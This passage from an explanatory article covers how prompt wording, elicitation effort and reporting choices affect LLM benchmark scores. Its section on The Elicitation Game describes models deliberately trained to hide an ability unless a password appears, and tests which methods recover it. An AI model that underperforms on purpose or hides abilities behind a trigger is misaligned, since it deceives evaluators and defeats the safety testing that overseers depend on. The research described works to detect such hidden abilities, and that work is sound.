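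This result is compatible with Messing's 2.7%, because many answers can change while the score hardly changes. Romanou and colleagues also made rougher changes to the prompts than Messing did, including typing errors and deleted words. They ran each prompt only once, so random variation in the replies may account for some of the changed answers.

A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. This figure can overstate the interaction between model and prompt, because it counts even a swap between two nearly tied models. The average rank correlation with the original order was about 0.9 for mild changes, such as extra spaces around punctuation, and about 0.65 for the most disruptive ones, which added quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt.

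### Rankings when each model has its own prompt

In all these comparisons, every model receives the same prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, examined what happens when the prompts differ between models. They tested six small embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers used for search, grouping or classification. Some embedding models accept an instruction describing the task, so they generated about 40 suitable instructions for each of 11 tasks.

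When one model got its best prompt for each task and the others got their worst, any of the six could come first, including the one that ranked last with the default prompts. The effect was smaller when the others kept their default prompts. One model, bge-large, rose from fifth place to third.

The models have at most 0.6 billion parameters, and their scores measure embedding quality, not how accurately a chat model chooses from a list. The best-against-worst test gives an upper limit on manipulation, as Kostiuk and Enevoldsen say, because nobody on a public leaderboard chooses their rivals' prompts.

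The test also doesn't show that the prompts interact with the models. In the shop's example without an interaction, both models respond to the prompts in the same way, but B can still come first because it scores 77% with prompt 1 while A scores 73% with prompt 2. Giving every model the same prompts would fix that problem but would not remove an interaction.

### Success rates across wordings

Averaging over prompts gives a fairer comparison, but two models with the same average can still behave very differently. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore calculated a success rate for each question, varying its wording while keeping the instructions fixed. They define a question's accessibility, A, as the share of its equivalent wordings that a model answers correctly, and the model's accessibility profile as the distribution of A over all the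 questions.

Two further scores follow from the profile. If a model receives k randomly chosen wordings of a question, then

- the chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ, and the average over questions is Access@k
- the chance of solving it every time is Aᵏ, and the average over questions is Reliable@k

Suppose the shop compares a steady model with a variable one. The steady model routes 60 of 100 messages correctly however the customer words them, and always misroutes the other 40. The variable model always routes 20 correctly and gets each of the other 80 right with half the wordings. For the variable model, Access@5 is 20 + 80 × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 97.5%, and Reliable@5 is 20 + 80 × 0.5⁵ = 22.5%.

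| | Average | At least once in five | Every time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Variable model | 60% | 97.5% | 22.5% |

The variable model is better if the shop can recognize a wrong choice of team and try again with another wording, but the steady model is better if nobody checks the result.

Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of models whose averages on the same benchmark were within 2 points of each other. With k = 5, the two scores ranked the models in opposite orders in 53% of the pairs. This is less surprising given the k = 2 case, where the two scores always add up to twice the average. If two models then have exactly the same average, a model that leads on one score must trail by the same amount on the other.

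The gaps in Reliable@5 and Access@5 both exceeded 2 points in only 11 of the 118 pairs. The largest reversal was on MMLU, where Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same average, but Llama 3 scored 10.0 points higher on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points lower on Access@5.

Random variation between replies does not explain these profiles. In 11 of 12 tests, two answers differed in correctness more often when the wording changed than when it stayed the same. On TruthfulQA, for example, Qwen3-8B's answers differed in correctness 17.2% of the time with different wordings and 6.6% with the same wording.

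Access@k needs more careful interpretation on selection tasks, because guesses can succeed. A model that guesses at random among four options will be right at least once in five attempts 76% of the time, and the evaluator needs an independent check to identify the right guess. Guessing hardly raises Reliable@5, since all five guesses are right only about 0.1% of the time.

Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, found that higher accuracy does not guarantee steadier answers when models label medical records under paraphrased instructions. Reasoning does not guarantee steadier answers either. When Faghih and colleagues turned on reasoning in six Qwen3 models, average accuracy on MMLU fell by 3.0 points, but the share of questions the models answered correctly under every wording fell by 10.9 points. On school mathematics,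 that share rose by more than accuracy did in all six models.

### Which summary score answers which question

An evaluator who has tested many prompts should choose what to report based on how people will use the model.

| Score | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average over prompts | How well does the model do with an ordinary prompt? | hides occasional failures |
| Best prompt | How well could it do after someone tunes the prompt? | rises with the number of prompts tried |
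| Worst prompt | How badly could it do with a reasonable prompt? | falls with the number of prompts tried |
| 5th percentile | How well does it do for someone with little skill at prompting? | takes many prompts to estimate |
| 95th percentile | How well does it do for an expert at prompting? | takes many prompts to estimate |

Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the average score across prompts for developers reporting on a new model, and the best score for a business that will use one fixed prompt. These scores can differ greatly. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B scored 74% with its best prompt, which tied it for first place, but averaged only 17% across prompts.

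One suggested score for products that must handle many tasks is best × (1 − (best − average)), where best and average are the model's highest and mean scores across prompts. Falcon's would be 0.74 × 0.43, or 0.32. A model with a best score of 50% and an average of 45% would get 0.48 and rank higher. The combined score favors consistency across prompts, but it doesn't measure how often the model would succeed in any actual use.

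Luck also inflates the best prompt's score. If the shop tries 50 equally good prompts on 100 messages, and any two prompts differ on 10 of them, with one right and the other wrong, the top prompt should score about 5 percentage points above the average. Mizrahi and colleagues advise checking the chosen prompt on new items.

*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) shows how much the best and worst scores of Llama-2-70B-chat depend on the number of prompts. The average score with one paraphrase was 29.2. With 11 paraphrases of each request, the worst score was 9.4 and the best was 54.9. The paper picks the worst paraphrase separately for each request, so no single way of prompting would produce the 9.4. That score is closer to the "every time" score than to the score of one bad prompt.

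Percentiles do not keep moving outwards as the evaluator adds prompts, but estimating them can be expensive. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, reduced the cost by running only a small sample of the possible pairs of prompt and item. They then estimated the missing results with a model of the form

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ is how well the prompt works and β is how hard the item is. On MMLU, they could estimate the percentiles for 100 prompts at the cost of about two ordinary runs. The 5th and 95th percentiles usually needed more data than the median. The formula also assumes that a better prompt helps on every item, so it cannot show which answers a prompt would change for the worse.

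Their data on 15 open models also show that the same model can rank first with every prompt even when the interaction between model and prompt is large. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had the highest average over all of MMLU's subjects with all 100 prompts, although the best prompts differed between models. Within a single subject, most models' scores varied by around 10 points across prompts, but much of that could be chance. On a subject with 250 questions, 100 equally good prompts would have an expected spread of about 7 points if, for any two prompts, the model answered 10% of the questions correctly with only one of them.

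Evaluators who report an average score can choose how many prompts to use based on the precision they need. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many prompts an evaluator must sample for a stable result, according to Faghih and colleagues. A simple version uses s, the standard deviation of a model's scores across prompts. The average over n randomly chosen prompts has a standard error of s/√n, so if s is 4 points, an evaluator would need about 16 prompts to estimate one model's average to within 2 points with 95% confidence.

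## Audits of published evaluations and the practice of elicitation

Readers of a published score usually cannot rerun the test with other prompts, so they depend on what its authors wrote about the prompt and settings. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited how much of this information authors disclose. They posted the audit in May 2026 and revised it in September.

### What authors disclose

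Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open index of research, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "large language model" or "ChatGPT". The search found 112,303 records. They used a DeepSeek model to screen the titles and abstracts, and kept the 18,574 papers that tested a named model on an applied task, such as a medical or legal one, and gave a numerical result. For 4,766 of these, they could also give the model the full text.

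The audit covered eight settings:

- how the researchers accessed the model
- temperature, which controls how random the replies are
- prompting strategy
- whether reasoning was on or off
- how much effort the model put into reasoning
- use of tools
- scaffolding, meaning the software that lets a model work in steps
- use of several cooperating models

The table shows how often the full texts gave some of this information and the date of the test. The figures for reasoning and tools cover only papers whose main model had those features.

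| Information | Share of full texts |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Reasoning on or off | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Use of tools | 5.6% |
| All the settings that applied | 1.2% |

A paper could presumably count toward the 72% for prompting strategy by mentioning "zero-shot prompting", which means giving no worked examples, without ever printing the prompt. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit by Ko and colleagues, who found the exact prompt in only 49% of 159 medical papers from leading journals. Without the exact prompt, a reader cannot tell whether the instructions were in the system message or in what order the options appeared.

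When an evaluation does not report its reasoning setting, readers also cannot tell whether placement is likely to matter. In Lin's experiment, placement affected GPT-5.4's score only when reasoning was off.

These rates may not hold for the whole literature, because the papers with readable full texts were not a random sample. Half were about medicine, compared with 28% of the others. Disclosure may be improving, since the share of full texts that reported all the applicable settings rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026.

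#### Why the audit suggests that papers understate ability

Gringras and Salahshoor argue that published tests lag behind what current models can do. Researchers often test an older model or the cheaper version of a newer one, and may test it without reasoning or tools. Yet in about half the abstracts, they state their conclusions about AI in general.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, the median paper's strongest model was 10.45 points behind the best model available at the time of the test. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 is 7.9 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap is uncertain because most papers gave no test date, so the researchers assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. When they assumed a year instead, the median gap fell to 3.83 points. It was 3.52 points in the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model included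 in the index.

One example of how weak settings might add up describes nine successive downgrades that take a coding score from 80.8% to 9.9%. Only three of the steps come from direct measurements on that benchmark, and each of those also switches to an older model. The example therefore cannot show how much a poor prompt or missing tools alone would lower the score.

The rest of the audit does not measure the score lost either. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any tests, and they acknowledge that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". An undisclosed setting may have lowered a score by only a few points, as turning reasoning off did for GPT-5 on Ku's law school test. The audit also recorded whether authors described their prompting strategy, not whether the strategy was good, so a fully disclosed prompt could still be a bad one.

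### When better wording looks like a better method

Even when authors publish their prompts, a comparison can mix the effect of a method with the effect of its wording. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *An Investigation of Prompt Variations for Zero-shot LLM-based Rankers*, found this problem in search-engine research, where a language model reorders documents by relevance to a query. One method, RankGPT, told the model in its system prompt that it was "RankGPT, an intelligent assistant". The prompt for a rival method, PRP, had no role-play. A difference between their scores could therefore come from the role-play as well as from the ranking algorithm.

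The researchers compared four kinds of algorithm. In a pointwise method, the model judges one document at a time. In a pairwise method it picks the better of two, and in a setwise method it picks the best of several. These three are selection tasks. In a listwise method, such as RankGPT, the model puts a whole list in order.

Sun and colleagues broke the published prompts into parts, added some wordings of their own, and combined them into 1,248 prompts, which they ran on five open models and three sets of queries. The table shows results for two of the models on one set of 43 queries. The score is nDCG@10, which is higher when more relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results, and has a maximum of 1. Where there were several published prompts, the table gives the range of their scores.

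| Method | Prompts tried | Flan-T5-XL, published | Flan-T5-XL, best | Llama 3 8B, published | Llama 3 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 768 | 0.605–0.669 | 0.701 | 0.376–0.481 | 0.533 |
| Pairwise | 48 | 0.685 | 0.699 | 0.674 | 0.674 |
| Listwise | 288 | 0.569–0.613 | 0.644 | 0.593–0.636 | 0.700 |
| Setwise | 144 | 0.681 | 0.696 | 0.673 | 0.700 |

On Flan-T5-XL, the pairwise method ranked first with the published prompts, but the pointwise method ranked first when each method had its best prompt. On Llama 3, the listwise method rose from third to a virtual tie for first. The algorithm still mattered, because no wording brought the pointwise method close to the others on Llama 3.

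Comparing the best scores is also unfair, because Sun and colleagues tried 768 pointwise prompts but only 48 pairwise ones, and chose the best of each using the same queries they used for the reported scores. If all the prompts for a method were equally good and their scores varied independently, the best of 768 would be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.2 for the best of 48. Some of the pointwise method's narrow lead on Flan-T5-XL may therefore be luck.

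Features that winning prompts share may not be why they won. Five-sixths of all the prompts Sun and colleagues tried included "tone words", such as "please" or a threat of punishment, so about 83% of the winners would include them even if tone words made no difference. The actual share was 82%, which doesn't support their suggestion that tone words may help.

Half of all the prompts included role-play, but it appeared in 80% of the winning pointwise prompts and only 13% of the winning listwise ones. RankGPT is a listwise method, so its role-play line may have hurt its performance. If so, adding the same line to every prompt would make the wording uniform but still favour some methods over others.

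### Too little elicitation and too much

Under-elicitation occurs when a weak prompt or setup makes a model look less able than it is. Suppose a safety test checks whether a model can pick out the exploitable flaw in a piece of software, and a poor prompt produces a score close to chance. The developer might then release the model without adequate safeguards, and an attacker with a better prompt could use the ability that the test missed. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025), research indicates that elicitation can improve performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more computing power in training.

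A low score cannot prove that no better prompt exists. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from the Institute's cybersecurity tests, in which raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe such a result as a lower bound on the model's ability.

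Over-elicitation is the opposite error. An evaluator can make it by tuning a prompt on the test items and reporting the score on those same items. Luck inflates the highest of many scores, and the highest-scoring prompt may also exploit a quirk of the test. If 70 of the shop's 100 messages concern billing, for example, tuning might favour a prompt with an instruction to choose Billing when in doubt. Even if the prompt scores as well on new items, that score can overstate what ordinary users will get, because few of them will spend days improving a prompt.

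Reporting only the best result and using poor prompts can both distort the same score. If an evaluator tries fifty poor prompts and reports the best result, the score may be too high for that prompt and still below what the model could do with a good one. The evaluator has no way to know whether the two errors cancel out.

### The AI Security Institute's protocol

The AI Security Institute developed its protocol to make elicitation experiments more consistent across its own teams. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) adds practical details and refers evaluators to the Institute's protocol for more. The Network is a group of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Together, their advice gives roughly this procedure for the shop:

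1. **Set a baseline and choose the analysis.** The shop decides what the tuned prompt has to beat, such as its plain instructional prompt, and how it will compare the two.
2. **Split the messages into three sets.** The Network suggests an exploratory set of perhaps 2 to 5 items, a tuning set of 70% to 80% and an evaluation set of 20% to 30%. No message should be in more than one set.
3. **Run a pilot.** The shop tries a few prompts on the exploratory messages, reads every reply and fixes obvious failures, such as refusals or a misconfigured chat template.
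4. **Improve the prompt on the tuning set.** The shop can clarify the instructions, change the format, ask for reasoning or provide tools. It records what it changed, why, and what happened to the score.
5. **Fix the prompt and test it on the evaluation set.** Nobody working on the prompt should look at these messages before this step.
6. **Report what failed as well as what worked.** The Institute shares negative results internally so that its teams do not repeat the same experiments.

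Steps 2 and 5 keep the tuning and evaluation messages separate so that tuning doesn't bias the final score. If the shop revises the prompt after a disappointing result on the evaluation set and tests it there again, those messages have become part of the tuning set. The shop then needs new messages for an unbiased score.

The suggested percentages work badly for small tests. With 100 messages, the shop might keep 25 for the final evaluation. At 80% accuracy, the standard error would be 8 points, too large for the shop to detect most of the prompt effects in recent models. With 1,000 messages, it could keep 400 and get a standard error of 2 points. The Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the number of items in the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more than the set's share of the data.

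A random split also cannot reveal a quirk that all the messages share. The prompt that defaults to Billing would do well on the evaluation set too, because about 70% of those messages would concern billing. It might fail the next month if a delivery strike changed what customers wrote about. The Institute's protocol covers such differences between tuning and test data. The shop could check for them by taking its evaluation messages from a later month.

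### Recovering an ability that a model hides

Evaluators rarely know a model's true ability, so they cannot tell how much of it their elicitation has missed. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, avoided this problem by training models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. They could then test whether other methods recovered the ability without the password. Some were ordinary "password-locked" models, and others were trained with a new method designed to make the ability harder to recover.

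On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds of model, but steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the models trained with the new method. Combining techniques also seemed to help. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning where possible.

The multiple-choice result is encouraging for selection tasks, but researchers had trained these models to perform below their ability. A model might fail an ordinary test for other reasons, such as an unclear instruction, and a different remedy could work best. Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, so a higher score afterwards does not always mean the model had the ability before.

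#### Chess moves in one block or many messages

Fine-tuning does not always remove a model's dependence on prompt structure. In *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024), Theodore Chapman gave GPT-3.5 Turbo unfinished chess games and asked for the next move. This resembles picking from a list, except that the model has to work out the legal moves itself.

Some prompts gave all the previous moves as one block of standard chess notation in a single user message. Others presented the game as a conversation, with one side's moves in user messages and the other side's in assistant messages. Before fine-tuning, the share of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to just over 25%, even among prompts that almost always produced something in the form of a chess move.

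Chapman then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each prompt. The differences among the single-block prompts largely disappeared, and those copies often chose the same moves. The copies trained on alternating messages still made more illegal moves and agreed less often with the other copies. The difference in the quality of legal moves was less clear. None of the fine-tuned copies made legal moves as consistently as GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that continues plain text. Without any fine-tuning, that model made illegal moves at most about 0.25% of the time.

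The post's original title was *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*. One reader objected that this was too broad, because more fine-tuning might have closed the gap, and suggested that the result might be specific to chess, since GPT-3.5 had probably seen a huge number of games in standard notation during training. The later title is narrower and fits the evidence better. Still, the experiment shows that someone who fine-tunes a model with one format can miss a better one. Fine-tuning can even make a model more dependent on a familiar prompt, as may have happened with Augur's fine-tuned model.

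Better prompting can also recover some of the chess ability that models seem to lose in a chat format. Willison (2024) describes later experiments by the blogger Dynomight, who got GPT-4o to play almost as well as the older Instruct model. The most helpful changes were adding three examples and having GPT-4o repeat all previous moves before choosing the next. An evaluator should therefore try several formats before fine-tuning, and again afterwards if the budget allows.

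### Tuned prompts or a common prompt

One reason to tune a prompt for each model is that a common prompt can favour one model by accident, as some of Sclar and colleagues' layouts did. Tuning is also closer to how a business with time to improve its prompt would use a model, and a safety evaluator needs to know what a determined attacker could achieve. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure" when the evaluator's claim is about capability.

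Using the same prompts for every model takes less work, is easier to reproduce and gives the evaluator fewer chances to favour a preferred model. If one model gets a week of tuning and another gets an hour, the difference in their scores partly measures the evaluator's effort. Developers can also influence scores. OpenAI gives outside evaluators advice on getting the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least one baseline test through Codex, its software for running agents. This may well reduce under-elicitation, but it could also give OpenAI's models an advantage over models whose developers offer less help.

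The right evaluation setup depends on the claim being made. OpenAI recommends the strongest credible setup for a claim about what one model can do, and either a shared setup or a set of standard ones chosen in advance for a controlled comparison. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly says scoring should always be the same for every model, but how far to standardize prompts depends on the purpose of the test.

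An evaluator can also standardize the tuning instead of the prompt, for example by giving each model the same number of candidate prompts, the same tuning items and the same computing budget, then testing each model once on the same evaluation set. This makes the tuning effort more equal, although the candidate prompts may still suit one model better.

Reporting the common-prompt score beside the tuned score would help readers choose a model. Suppose model A scores 78% with the common prompt and 84% after tuning, while model B scores 80% and 81%. B would be the better choice for a team that plans to use the common prompt, and A for one that has the resources to tune.

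### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge these choices only if the evaluator reports them. In *PREP-Eval* (2026), Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose that evaluators also write down their plan before collecting the main data. They borrow this practice, called pre-registration, from fields such as medicine and psychology, where it discourages researchers from reporting only their most favourable results. Filling in a factsheet after the test protects less well against this, because by then the evaluator knows which results look good.

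Under *PREP-Eval v1.0*, the evaluator submits the plan to a repository that records the date, then runs pilot tests before the full experiment. If the pilot reveals a problem, the evaluator can change the plan but must document the change. Pre-registration therefore allows tuning. The shop doesn't have to know its final prompt in advance, but it can specify how many prompts it will try, which messages it will use and how it will choose the final prompt. A plan can still include poor prompts, so pre-registration does more to prevent over-elicitation than under-elicitation.

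For a selection task, a useful report would include:

- the claim under test, and whether the evaluator used a common prompt or tuned one for each model
- the exact input, including role markers, any default system message and the order of the options
- the model version, test date, reasoning setting, token limit and tools
- the rule for reading answers, the valid-answer rate and the number of refusals
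- every prompt tried, the items used for tuning and the rule for choosing the final prompt
- the score on the evaluation set with its uncertainty, and any changes from the plan

Much of this can go in a file published with the paper. Gringras and Salahshoor's three core items are the exact model version, the level of capability the authors claim to measure, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting these would add only about two sentences to a typical methods section.
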